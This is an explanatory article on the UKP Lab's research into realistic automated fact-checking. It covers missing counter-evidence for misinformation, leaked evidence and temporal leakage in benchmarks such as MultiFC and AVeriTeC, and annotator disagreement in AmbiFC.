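# Iryna Gurevych's UKP Lab on realistic automated fact-checking

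## Why can a system that looks for counter-evidence not refute most misinformation?

Automated fact-checking software takes a claim, finds evidence and predicts whether the claim is true. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language, build it mainly to help journalists, who cannot check false claims as fast as people post them. Iryna Gurevych heads the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and her group has argued for several years that this software solves an easier problem than the one fact-checkers face. Max Glockner, a doctoral student in the lab, led the central paper, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (December 2022), with Gurevych and Yufang Hou of IBM Research. They argued that the usual software can refute a false claim only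 if evidence against it is already available, and that for most misinformation it is not.

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, describe the standard design as a pipeline. After a person or another program picks a claim worth checking, the system retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict and produces a justification. The verdict labels the claim based on the evidence, usually as supported, refuted or not enough information. Most systems assume that some collection of documents is trustworthy, such as Wikipedia or the results of a search engine. Evidence then means whatever the system can retrieve from that collection, and a claim counts as true if it agrees with that evidence. Researchers still work this way. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) lists much the same steps, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*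 (2026) instructs a language model, in one of its roles, to look for "counterevidence, missing qualifiers and context errors" in a fixed set of passages.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used benchmark for this pipeline, with 185,445 claims. Annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into short claims, then altered the claims by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators searched Wikipedia for sentences that supported or refuted each claim. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each one, whereas a professional fact-check can take hours or days, according to Guo and colleagues. One of the false claims in FEVER is that Telemundo is an English-language television network. A system that retrieves the right Wikipedia page will find that Telemundo broadcasts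 in Spanish, and can answer "refuted". This works because when someone makes a false claim by altering a Wikipedia sentence, the original sentence is normally still there to refute it.

### A claim nobody had denied

Glockner and colleagues compare the Telemundo claim with one that people really did spread, that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. To refute it in the FEVER manner, a system would need a document stating that vaccine production will not kill sharks. Nobody has a reason to write that document before the rumour exists. Vaccine makers publish ingredients and health agencies publish trial results, but these don't mention sharks. If the killing were real, reporters would probably have covered it. A true claim of this kind therefore leaves supporting evidence, but no text contradicts a false one until fact-checkers have dealt with it. Their text can't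 help a system refute a new claim, though benchmarks often include such texts.

Nguyen (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccines won’t lead to the deaths of a half million sharks*, did the check for PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The Facebook post, from December 2021, named no vaccine and gave no mechanism, so Nguyen first worked out that it was probably about squalene, an oily compound abundant in shark livers, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. That led to the likely origin of the number, a statement from late 2020 by Shark Allies, an advocacy group. Nguyen could then test the reasoning behind the post. None of the nine COVID-19 vaccines then in use around the world contained squalene. Three of the 137 that had been in development did, but none of the three had been approved. The New York Times had looked into the half-million figure and found that it depended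 on too many unknowns. PolitiFact rated the claim false. Nguyen had shown that the reason for believing the claim was bad, without showing that no shark would die.

Glockner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counter-evidence. *Global counter-evidence* makes the claim itself impossible, whatever the claimant relied on. For example, official income statistics can rule out the claim that the poorest Americans gained most in the 1980s. *Local counter-evidence* refutes the reasoning behind a claim. A list of vaccine ingredients does not directly contradict the claim about sharks, and is relevant only because that claim depends on squalene. Local counter-evidence therefore works only with a *source guarantee*, the assurance that the evidence found is, or refers to, what the claimant based the claim on. This requires *context availability*, which is access to the setting in which the claim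 first appeared, so that one can understand the claim and, if necessary, trace it across platforms.

A fact-checker who has the source guarantee needs to prove much less. According to one rumour in the paper, the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The tax legislation behind the rumour does not specifically contradict this. But a fact-checker who knows that the rumour comes from that legislation only needs to show that the legislation does not support it.

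### What fact-checkers did with 100 false claims

To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues drew 100 claims at random, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, another US fact-checking site. All were rated from "mostly false" down to "pants on fire". Half came from MultiFC, an existing dataset of claims from before 2019, and half from 2020 and 2021. For each claim, they read the whole fact-checking article, decided whether the journalists had relied on knowing the claimant's source, and identified their main strategy. They set aside 25 claims, such as scam web pages and misleading photographs, as outside the scope of text-based systems, which left 75.

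| Primary strategy | Needs the source guarantee | Before 2019 | 2020–21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local counter-evidence | yes | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Global counter-evidence | no | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Non-credible source, such as satire | yes | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| No supporting evidence exists | no | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So 49 of the 75 refutations, or 65%, needed the source guarantee. In some of these cases, the source was not credible. For example, a story that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article. A fact-checker who knows this can refute the story without researching Obama's relatives.

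The paper gives two figures for global counter-evidence, 20% and 26%, both based on the same 20 claims. The first is a share of all 100 claims, and the second is a share of the 75 that remained after the exclusions (strictly 26.7%). Dividing by 75 is fairer because text retrieval can't be expected to work on some of the excluded claims, such as a photograph of a baby dragon.

Even the 20 claims are not all easy to refute. An interview transcript is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever asked Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus. The claim that illegal immigration was on nobody's mind until Donald Trump brought it up when announcing his run for president is harder, because a system has to find the date of the announcement and then count how often people mentioned the subject before and after it. A pipeline that handles the Telemundo example may well fail at this, so actual systems could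 refute fewer than the 20 in 75 that the design could refute in theory.

### The circularity argument

A count of what journalists did does not show that software could not do the same. Glockner and colleagues give a separate argument that it could not, and this argument is the main support for their conclusion.

One of their examples is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures. The protest was real, but it was about gas extraction. Suppose a system that has only the text of the claim searches for evidence and finds a report on the gas protest. The report refutes the claim only if both describe the same event, and the wording of the two texts doesn't show whether they do. If the claim were true, there would have been two protests, and the report would be irrelevant. The system could use the report to refute the claim only if it already knew that the claim misdescribes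 the gas protest, and is therefore false.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* describes two ways around this problem. A system can get the source guarantee from something other than the claim's content, such as the context of the original post, or it can find global counter-evidence, which doesn't require the guarantee. Some of the lab's later work uses the first approach and gives the system the claimant's source. The standard pipeline works from the claim's content alone, so it can use only global counter-evidence.

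This seems right for the Dutch protest but is much less clear for the sharks. To connect the claim with squalene, a fact-checker has to guess why anybody would link vaccines to sharks. That guess does not presuppose that the claim is false, because a true claim about sharks and vaccines would rest on squalene too. The history of the rumour supports this. Snopes investigated it in October 2020, fourteen months before the post that PolitiFact checked. It traced the rumour to Shark Allies and got an explanation from the group by email. At least five vaccine candidates used shark squalene at the time. Although Snopes had found the source, CIMPLE, an online database of fact-checks, lists its verdict as "uncertain" rather than false.

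PolitiFact had little guarantee that it had found the claim's source, either. Nguyen writes that the post "appears to be" about squalene and that the Shark Allies statement "seems to be the basis" for it. That is a sensible inference, and software can attempt the same kind: list the ways the claim might have come about, search for each, and check the results. The problem is therefore strictly circular where the evidence redescribes the same event, but less so where it disputes a mechanism that a well-informed reader could guess. Glockner and colleagues do not report how many of their 49 source-dependent claims fall into each group, though only the strictly circular cases justify the word "cannot".

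Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) addressed this point explicitly in *AVeriTeC*. Their dataset has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and records who made each claim. It provides no source guarantee, but they argue that the claimant's reasons can be recovered by asking questions about the claim and answering them from the web. Annotators did this with evidence that predated the claim, as far as the search tool could date it. Then a new annotator, who had not seen the fact-checking article, had to reach the same verdict from the questions and answers alone. Depending on the part of the dataset, 57% to 62% of the claims were labelled as refuted, and only 6% to 9% as lacking enough evidence.

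Older evidence was enough to refute most of AVeriTeC's false claims, which seems to count against the lab's argument. But the annotators wrote their questions by following the fact-checking article, and they preferred evidence from the documents it linked to. A journalist had already worked out where the claim came from, and the questions could reflect that knowledge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also discarded any claim whose verdicts didn't match after two rounds of annotation, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. AVeriTeC is therefore good evidence that refuting material usually exists for someone who knows where to look, but weaker evidence that a system given only the claim could find it.

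Retrieving evidence does make systems somewhat better at judging claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports verdict accuracy on 500 AVeriTeC claims of 53.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without evidence and 75.2% for the best system with retrieval, which used Llama 3.1. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61% on those claims, so the gain from retrieval is real but smaller than the gap between the two systems suggests. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Verdict accuracy also measures only whether the label is correct, and a system can get the label right with a bad refutation.

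### Could a system reason from silence?

When counter-evidence is missing, a fact-checker can treat the lack of credible reporting as a reason to doubt a claim. If half a million sharks were about to die, credible outlets would report it. None does, so the claim is probably false. Glockner and colleagues agree that credible outlets would report such an event, and the journalists in their sample refuted five claims because no trusted evidence supported them. This practice fits PolitiFact's principle that the burden of proof is on the person making the statement.

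How strongly silence from credible sources counts against a claim depends on the chance *r* that they would have reported the matter by now if it were true. If they would report nothing when it is false, silence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − *r*. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true drops to about 5% with *r* = 0.95, but only to 41% with *r* = 0.3. Silence is therefore strong evidence about events that the press could hardly miss and weak evidence about anything obscure, technical or very recent. Misinformation does best when people want answers and credible ones are scarce, which is when *r* is low.

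The inference fails at a different step for the shark rumour, because the press did report it. Discovery's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Threatens Shark Populations* (2020) repeated the conservationists' warning in September 2020. Shark Allies' *Half a Million Sharks Could Be Killed* shows that VICE World News put the half-million figure in a headline. In autumn 2020, a system that searched for the claim's wording would have found support for it. By December 2021, when the Facebook post appeared, the same search could also have found a rebuttal, since Nguyen's source list includes an October 2020 New York Times article headlined "Coronavirus Vaccine Makers Are Not Mass-Slaughtering Sharks".

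This makes the shark post a rather poor example of the problem. The rumour was not clearly false when it was new and nobody had rebutted it, and by the time PolitiFact called it false, a rebuttal had been in print for over a year. The Dutch protest is a better example. In the lecture slides *Facts n’ Fiction*, Gurevych (2025) uses another claim, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and notes that "(Initially) no contradicting evidence exists". The word in brackets rightly limits the argument to the early life of a false claim, which is also when a fact-check is most useful.

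A system would also have to be trained differently to treat a lack of supporting evidence as refutation. Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as Colombian does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information". A model trained on such labels will abstain where a journalist might rule against the speaker. A system that did treat missing evidence as refutation could look better than it is. In the 20,274 PolitiFact verdicts that Glockner and colleagues collected, fewer than 10% of the claims checked in 2021 were correct, so a program that rejected every claim without looking anything up would have wrongly rejected fewer than one in ten. It would also not have helped a reader who believed a false claim, because effective debunking has to state the correct fact and explain the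 mistake, as Glockner and colleagues note from earlier research.

### How much 75 claims can carry

The sample is small, but the main result holds after allowing for ordinary sampling error. Of the 75 claims, 49 need the source guarantee, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 75% for that share. The interval for global counter-evidence is about 18% to 38%.

There is limited evidence that the coding is reliable. In a pilot, two authors agreed on nine of ten applicable claims, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere between roughly 60% and 98%. Still, twelve of the 49 source-dependent codings would have to be wrong, all in the same direction, for such claims to fall below half, which seems unlikely. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2025) have since released the data from the manual analysis under the paper's title, so others can check the coding by recoding the claims.

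The rule of one primary strategy per claim is a bigger worry, because it records only the route that a journalist took. A journalist who has traced a story to a satire site has no reason to look for evidence that the story is impossible. Some of the 49 claims may therefore have had global counter-evidence that nobody needed. The paper acknowledges that more than one strategy can refute the same claim, and in places it discusses the alternatives. For example, official statistics would be the obvious way to refute the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, but no comparable statistics existed, so the fact-checkers showed that the claim relied on a decade-old document. For the sample as a whole, though, the count of 20 covers only claims where journalists mainly used global counter-evidence, and such evidence could have existed for more.

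Glockner and colleagues say that their findings cover only textual claims that professional fact-checkers selected, a fraction of all misinformation, and that their sample has the same biases in topic, language and geography as PolitiFact and Snopes. They treat the fact-checkers' verdicts as correct, although they cite a study that judged 11% of PolitiFact's checked claims uncheckable. Both organisations mostly check claims from English-speaking countries with rich resources and trusted government documents. Where official records are poor, global counter-evidence is presumably harder to find, so the problem would be worse there than in the paper's sample.

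The interviews in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), however, found "a significant diversity in the methods used". Staff at Full Fact, a British organisation, generally gather documents and then check whether they are consistent with the claim, which is closer to the automated pipeline than tracing a rumour to its origin. A sample from Full Fact might therefore contain more global counter-evidence. The 25 excluded claims also matter more than in 2022, since Gurevych's slides, drawing on a 2024 survey, put the share of claims that involve images or other media at 80%.

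## Do benchmark scores depend on evidence that did not exist when the claim was made?

If most false claims lack counter-evidence when they first spread, it is odd that benchmarks built from real claims contain any. Glockner and colleagues explain that researchers often gathered the evidence long after journalists had checked the claims, when the journalists' conclusions were also on the web. A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark by finding those conclusions instead of working out whether the claims are true.

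Glockner and colleagues therefore set two requirements for evidence in a realistic dataset. It must be *sufficient*, meaning that a human could justify the verdict from it, and *unleaked*, meaning that it contains no information that existed only after fact-checkers had dealt with the claim. Meeting both is hard because sufficient evidence is easiest to find in a published fact-check, and everything in a fact-check counts as leaked when the claim is new. They then rated 16 datasets.

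| Where the evidence comes from | Datasets | Sufficient | Unleaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various sources, for false claims that people invented or reworded | 6 | yes | not applicable |
| The fact-checking article itself | 2 | yes | no |
| Wikipedia, scientific papers and similar texts | 2 | no | yes |
| Documents that the fact-checkers used | 3 | no | yes |
| Search engine results | 3 | no | no |

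The six datasets in the top row contain no real-world misinformation. Their makers altered true claims, rephrased search queries or had players write false claims in a game, so the refuting text existed from the start. None of the ten datasets with real misinformation meets both requirements.

One of those ten came from Gurevych's lab. In *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking*, Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues (2019) collected 6,422 claims from Snopes and 16,509 passages that Snopes quoted as evidence. At least six crowd workers judged each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or expressing no stance. They found no stance in 45.5% of the passages, support in 40.8% and refutation in 13.7%, although false claims outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. Glockner and colleagues rate this evidence as insufficient. They explain that a fact-check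 often quotes the rumour's source, which supports the claim, or a document that undermines the reasoning behind the claim but may not mention the claim itself.

That rating is harsher than the stance figures alone justify. The workers judged passages one at a time and recorded a stance only where a passage referred explicitly to the claim, so a passage without a stance could still help to refute the claim when combined with others. About 30% of the linked documents came from false-news and satire sites, and a reader who recognised the site would have a good reason to reject the claim. Better support for the rating is that the balance of supporting and refuting passages correlated only weakly (0.16) with the verdict. A system that weighs passages for and against a claim, as the standard pipeline does, would do badly here. But neither group asked people to reach a verdict from all of a claim's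 passages together, which would test sufficiency directly.

### Leaks in MultiFC

Glockner and colleagues looked most closely at MultiFC, which combines claims and verdicts from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google search results. They took 16,244 false or misleading claims and searched the snippets for two signs that fact-checks had leaked into the evidence: a fact-checking outlet's web address, or a phrase such as "hoax", "Snopes" or "fact check". They found such an address for 8,999 claims, such a phrase for 9,656, and at least one of the two for 11,267. The paper reports this last figure as 69.7% of the claims, but the counts give 69.4%.

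A program that searches for the word "fake" makes mistakes, so the researchers checked by hand 100 claims it had flagged and 100 it had not. They found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the others. These figures imply that about 77% of the false claims in MultiFC had leaked evidence.

Apart from leaked evidence, the unflagged sample contained little that could refute a claim. Only 15 of the 100 claims had unleaked evidence against any part of them, and ten of those also had leaked evidence. Forty claims had supporting evidence. In 35 of these cases the evidence was itself misinformation, and in the other five the claim had later come true. This fits the argument that counter-evidence is usually missing, though one set of search results is a weak test of what a determined journalist could have found.

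Removing a claim's own fact-check from the search results does not stop the leaks, because several organisations check the same claim and other websites repeat their findings. For the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, the leak was a Pinterest page with the words "Fake news reports that". Some later papers describe this wrongly. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, write that evidence in datasets such as MultiFC often comes from the same article that states the ruling, but that is true only of the two datasets that use the fact-checking article as evidence. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) lists annotator comments, verdict hints and incomplete context, but leaves out other fact-checkers and reposts. If the claim's own article were the only source of leaks, blocking one web address per claim would fix the benchmark. Chrysidis,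 Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, describe the problem correctly.

### Did the model need the leaks?

To test whether models exploit leaks, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict verdicts from the claim and its snippets. On PolitiFact claims, BERT scored 59.3 where the program had detected a leak and 25.9 where it had not. On Snopes claims, it scored 68.7 and 57.2. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) with recall (the share of the claims with that label that it finds). Glockner and colleagues call their score micro-F1, but their detailed results show that it is an average of the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label is.

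The Snopes gap by itself is not evidence that leaks raise scores, because the mix of labels could explain it. Among the Snopes test claims with a detected leak, 73% were labeled "false", compared with 56% of the others. On the same measure, a program that always answered "false" would score about 62 on the claims with leaks and 40 on the others, a gap of about 21 points, which is larger than BERT's. PolitiFact's six labels are much more evenly spread, so the mix of labels doesn't explain the gap there. But the claims with leaks might still be easier for another reason, such as being more famous.

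Glockner and colleagues tested this in a control experiment in the paper's appendix, using claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets. They gave a model trained on snippets alone either the leaked snippets or the unleaked ones. They also trained a model on claims without evidence. The table shows the accuracy of each, along with the score for always giving the most common label.

| What the model received | PolitiFact (2,103 claims) | Snopes (481 claims) |
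|---|---|---|
| Leaked snippets | 57.6% | 71.9% |
| Unleaked snippets | 25.8% | 60.5% |
| The claim alone | 28.8% | 70.4% |
| Nothing (most common label) | 19.9% | 73.4% |

On the same PolitiFact claims, the model's accuracy fell by more than half without the leaked evidence. With unleaked evidence, it did no better than with the claim alone. On Snopes, the leaks mainly made the model answer "false" more often. It identified 93.5% of the false claims and 14.0% of the true ones with leaked snippets, compared with 73.9% of the false claims and 33.3% of the true ones with unleaked snippets. With either set of snippets, it did not beat a program that always answers "false".

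The model had learned from a mixture of leaked and unleaked snippets, and Glockner and colleagues did not train another on unleaked snippets alone. The low PolitiFact score therefore shows that a model trained partly on leaked snippets does badly when it has none, as would be the case for any new claim. Unleaked evidence could still be useful to a model trained only on that kind.

### Keeping later evidence out

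AVeriTeC was partly a response to this problem. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited annotators' searches to pages published before the claim and barred them from using the claim's own fact-check as evidence. They also split the dataset by time, with the test claims later than the training claims. A model whose training data ended before the test period could not have read the verdicts on the test claims.

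The dataset's creators call their guarantee against leaks of later evidence approximate. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. Where annotators could not date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which can be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. There is probably another gap, because the date filter applied only to the search tool, and documents linked from the fact-check could be later than the claim.

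Later work with the dataset has also had problems with dates. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a competition on an enlarged test set, a date format error let pages published after the claim into the document collection for some of the 1,215 new test claims. The organisers released a corrected collection and doubted that the error had much effect on any group of participants. *PASS-FC* (2025), a checking system tested on AVeriTeC, accepts anything published before the verification date. It can therefore use pages published between the claim and the fact-check, when other outlets may already be refuting the claim.

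Search engines' date filters do not reliably exclude later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. For example, a page about North Korean missiles first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. Other old pages had new headlines in a sidebar or gave a false date for their last update. The order of the results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, ranks articles about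 conflict in the Middle East near the top.

These leaks make a model look like a much better forecaster. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Their model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with only the pages that leaked strongly. The 0.11 score is close to a worst case, because they chose 93 questions for which some page revealed the answer and then removed the harmless pages. They also collected about 100 pages per question, so a system that reads five would find fewer leaks. They did not test fact-checking, but they name AVeriTeC among the projects that rely on the same kind of filter.

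Chrysidis and colleagues filter by content instead, with a classifier they trained on 91,632 articles to separate fact-checks from credible and unreliable news. It is correct 79.5% of the time using titles alone and up to 94.4% using the full text and a credibility rating for the website. They then applied it to the evidence in other datasets. For VERITE, a benchmark of images with captions, it labelled 35.3% of the evidence titles found on the web as fact-checks. This estimate is rough because it comes from the version that reads only titles. The filter would struggle to catch leaks that don't look like fact-checks, such as ordinary news stories that repeat the verdict, and it would remove fact-checks that were already public when the claim appeared. Chrysidis and colleagues did not measure how removing leaks affects the performance of fact-checking systems, but they expect a drop for systems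 that relied on leaks.

### How much hindsight is left in AVeriTeC

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure how much AVeriTeC scores still depend on evidence published after the claim. They looked for the publication date of each claim's supplied evidence in the web address or the page's metadata, then built a set of *point-in-time evidence* from pages published no later than the claim. An open language model, Qwen3-14B, judged 2,513 claims twice, once with up to five pieces of point-in-time evidence and once with up to five pieces from the unfiltered pool. Its accuracy was 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with unfiltered evidence, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding. With no evidence, its accuracy was 75.3%.

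The 6.3 points include more than the effect of hindsight. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence that they could date to before the claim, so the model received none in the point-in-time condition. The gap for these claims was 9.0 points, and much of it may reflect the value of having any evidence. For the other 46%, the model had evidence in both conditions, and the gap was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points as an upper limit on strict hindsight, because the date filter also removes pages that they could not date.

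Missing dates are also why the 54% does not prove that earlier evidence was absent. For 40% of the evidence, the only available date was when the Internet Archive saved the page. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had the pages archived when they built the dataset, after the claims had appeared, so a late archive date is almost no indication of when a page was published. Another 19% had no date, often because the page was on social media or behind a paywall. Of the evidence that Lu and Setiawan could date reliably, 81% was from the day of the claim or earlier. If the undated pages are similar to the dated ones, most of the 54% had earlier evidence.

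Even the 3.1-point accuracy gap may come mostly from the model having less evidence overall, rather than from losing evidence that appeared after the claim. The date filter removed 68% of what the model would otherwise have read, but only 7.7% had a trustworthy date after the claim. Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers. The corresponding share there was nearly as high, at 5.8%, but the accuracy gap was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. The main difference is that 91% of the QuanTemp++ evidence passed the date filter, so the model lost little of it. The two datasets differ in other ways, including how Lu and Setiawan dated the pages, so this comparison is only suggestive.

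The true effect could also be larger. A page with an early publication date may contain later updates, as El Lahib and colleagues found, and would still count as point-in-time evidence. Lu and Setiawan also removed fact-checking sites from both conditions, and those sites were a large part of the problem in MultiFC. Their definition also differs from the 2022 rules, under which a news story about a Coca-Cola campaign counts as unleaked although it appeared four weeks after a false claim about that campaign, because it draws on neither the fact-check nor any new event. A date filter would remove it. Still, nothing in these results suggests that AVeriTeC has a problem on the scale of MultiFC, where more than 30 points of PolitiFact accuracy depended on leaks.

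### Memorised outcomes

Filtering the evidence does not remove what a language model learned in training. AVeriTeC's test claims end in December 2021, so its split by time no longer ensures that they are newer than a current model's training data. Newer benchmarks soon have the same problem. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) required evidence from before the claim, but only 22 of its test claims date from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends.

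To test for memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders for people, places, dates and other named entities. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%, while the share for false claims rose from 85% to 94%. Because most of the claims are false, the gain on false claims nearly offset the loss on true ones. With the names hidden, the model was about as accurate as it would have been if it had labelled every claim false.

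Hiding the names in a claim also makes it harder to judge, even if the model doesn't remember the outcome. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. With the names hidden, GPT-2-XL accepted 69% of the true claims, up from 39%. They conclude that most of Qwen3-14B's drop occurs because it had relied on remembered outcomes.

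That conclusion goes further than the test allows. One of their examples is the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. With the names hidden, it becomes a claim that some country has developed a vaccine to fight some person, because the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name. Nobody could verify that, so "false" is a reasonable answer. GPT-2-XL is a poor control because it could hardly do the task. Its accuracy with the names visible was 60.6%, below the 67.9% for always answering "false". A capable model could also use names to retrieve facts that were public before the claim, which is ordinary background knowledge. The test shows that Qwen3-14B depends on information associated with the names, but not how much of that information dates from after the claim. Testing on claims made after a model's training data ends would be more convincing.

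### When a published fact-check is fair evidence

When people repeat a false claim, an existing fact-check of it is the best evidence. Glockner and colleagues call published fact-checks highly valuable and say that automatic methods should use them to match new posts with claims journalists have already checked. But they object to counting success with fact-checks as evidence that a system can refute new claims.

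Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, show how reuse could work. They took 13,106 PolitiFact articles, removed the sentences that state the verdict, and had language models rewrite the remaining evidence as statements that make sense on their own. "He took office in 2019", for instance, becomes a sentence that names the person and the office. The rewritten evidence was easier to find. With the best model, a score for how high the first relevant statement ranks in the search results rose from 0.43 to 0.59, where 1 means it always ranks first. When the models chose the evidence themselves from the whole article, the best of them reached an F1 of 0.81 in separating true from false claims, compared with at most 0.68 for the original sentences with links. However, each claim was tested with evidence from its own fact-check, so the results show that the statements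 preserve what the journalists found, but not yet how well they work when a rumour returns in a different form.

Benchmarks that allow open web search mix the two tasks. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, built from Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for misleading posts. Web search raised the F1 of xAI's Grok 4.3 from 72 to 84 and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67 to 78. The notes date from 2025 and the tests from 2026, so some of this gain may come from pages that appeared after the claims. Singh and colleagues say that most of the checking is already done once a helpful note exists.

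Point-in-time evidence allows both uses, provided that the cutoff is the date of the post being checked, not the date the rumour first appeared. The New York Times rebuttal from October 2020 is fair evidence against the shark post of December 2021, but a benchmark that supplied it for the same rumour in September 2020 would give away the answer.

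## What should a system answer when the evidence allows several readings?

Even good evidence does not always settle a claim. Gurevych's lab and researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere built a dataset around this problem, presented in *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė et al., 2024). One claim in the dataset is that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois. According to the Wikipedia passage used as evidence, the law concerns secret recording. Some annotators answered "refuted", because people may record openly. Others answered "neutral", the dataset's term for not enough information, because the claim doesn't specify whether the recording is secret. No annotator thought the passage supported the claim as a whole.

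A dataset with one correct verdict per claim has to treat one of these groups as wrong. AmbiFC keeps all the answers, and the model's task is to predict a *soft label*, the distribution of the annotators' verdicts.

The claims come from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine. Crowd workers rewrote each question as a statement, keeping as many of its words as possible. Workers then went through the whole Wikipedia page that answered the question, in passages of up to 20 sentences, marking each sentence as supporting, refuting or neutral and giving a verdict on each passage. Two people read every passage, and at least three more read it if either had found support or refutation. The dataset contains 10,722 claims and 51,369 pairs of a claim and a passage. Workers could also flag a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant.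 About 52% of the pairs have at least one such flag and form the "uncertain" subset.

In an earlier version, described in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) removed disagreement by merging the answers into single labels with MACE, a statistical method that infers the most likely correct label from several annotators. They report that annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248. So annotators mostly disagreed about whether a passage was sufficient evidence, and much less often about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

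### Ambiguity or carelessness?

Glockner and colleagues argue that the annotators were not merely careless. This matters because a model trained on soft labels would learn to imitate careless mistakes. In a manual review, they found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of the tasks checked, far too few to explain the uncertain subset, where at least 93% of the pairs have conflicting verdicts. But the review counted only clear breaches, and the median annotator spent 23 seconds on a paragraph.

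Glockner and colleagues also looked at which sentences annotators had marked as evidence in 15,814 highly contested pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.264 among all the annotators of a pair and 0.565 among those who had given the same verdict. Annotators who reached the same verdict therefore tended to rely on the same sentences, which would not have happened if they had clicked at random.

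But the task's rules cause part of this increase. Anyone who found no evidence in a passage had to answer "neutral", so grouping people by verdict partly separates those who marked sentences from those who marked none. Comparing only the annotators who answered "supported" or "refuted" would avoid this. The result also doesn't rule out shared mistakes, since two people who both overlook the word "surreptitiously" will probably mark the same sentence.

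The researchers then examined the language of 384 pairs for causes of disagreement. They recorded whether the verdict depended on something the text leaves implicit, and estimated how much each kind of inference lowered agreement.

| What the verdict depends on | Example claim | Change in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness: a word with blurred boundaries | Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | −0.65 |
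| Underspecification: a missing condition | You cannot have a skunk as a pet | −0.61 |
| Probabilistic reasoning: what is likely but not stated | It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | −0.56 |
| Presupposition: what the text takes for granted | The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship | −0.38 |
| Implicature: what the text suggests | Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | −0.30 |
| Coreference: whether two phrases mean the same thing | Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of The Office | −0.30 |

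These factors, together with controls such as claim length, explain 36.7% of the variation in agreement. That is a lot for a simple model, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Negation in the claim also lowered agreement, probably because it confused people, which is closer to error than to ambiguity. One author coded 364 of the 384 pairs alone. Vague claims are also easy to misread, so a correlation with vagueness cannot separate valid second readings from mistakes.

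Research on other labelling tasks supports the view that much disagreement comes from the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators. In the studies with more reliable annotation, the models agreed with a human about 89% of the time on texts where two other humans agreed, and 66% of the time where those two disagreed. If disagreement came only from individual lapses, knowing that two people disagreed would be of little help in predicting how well a model matches a third.

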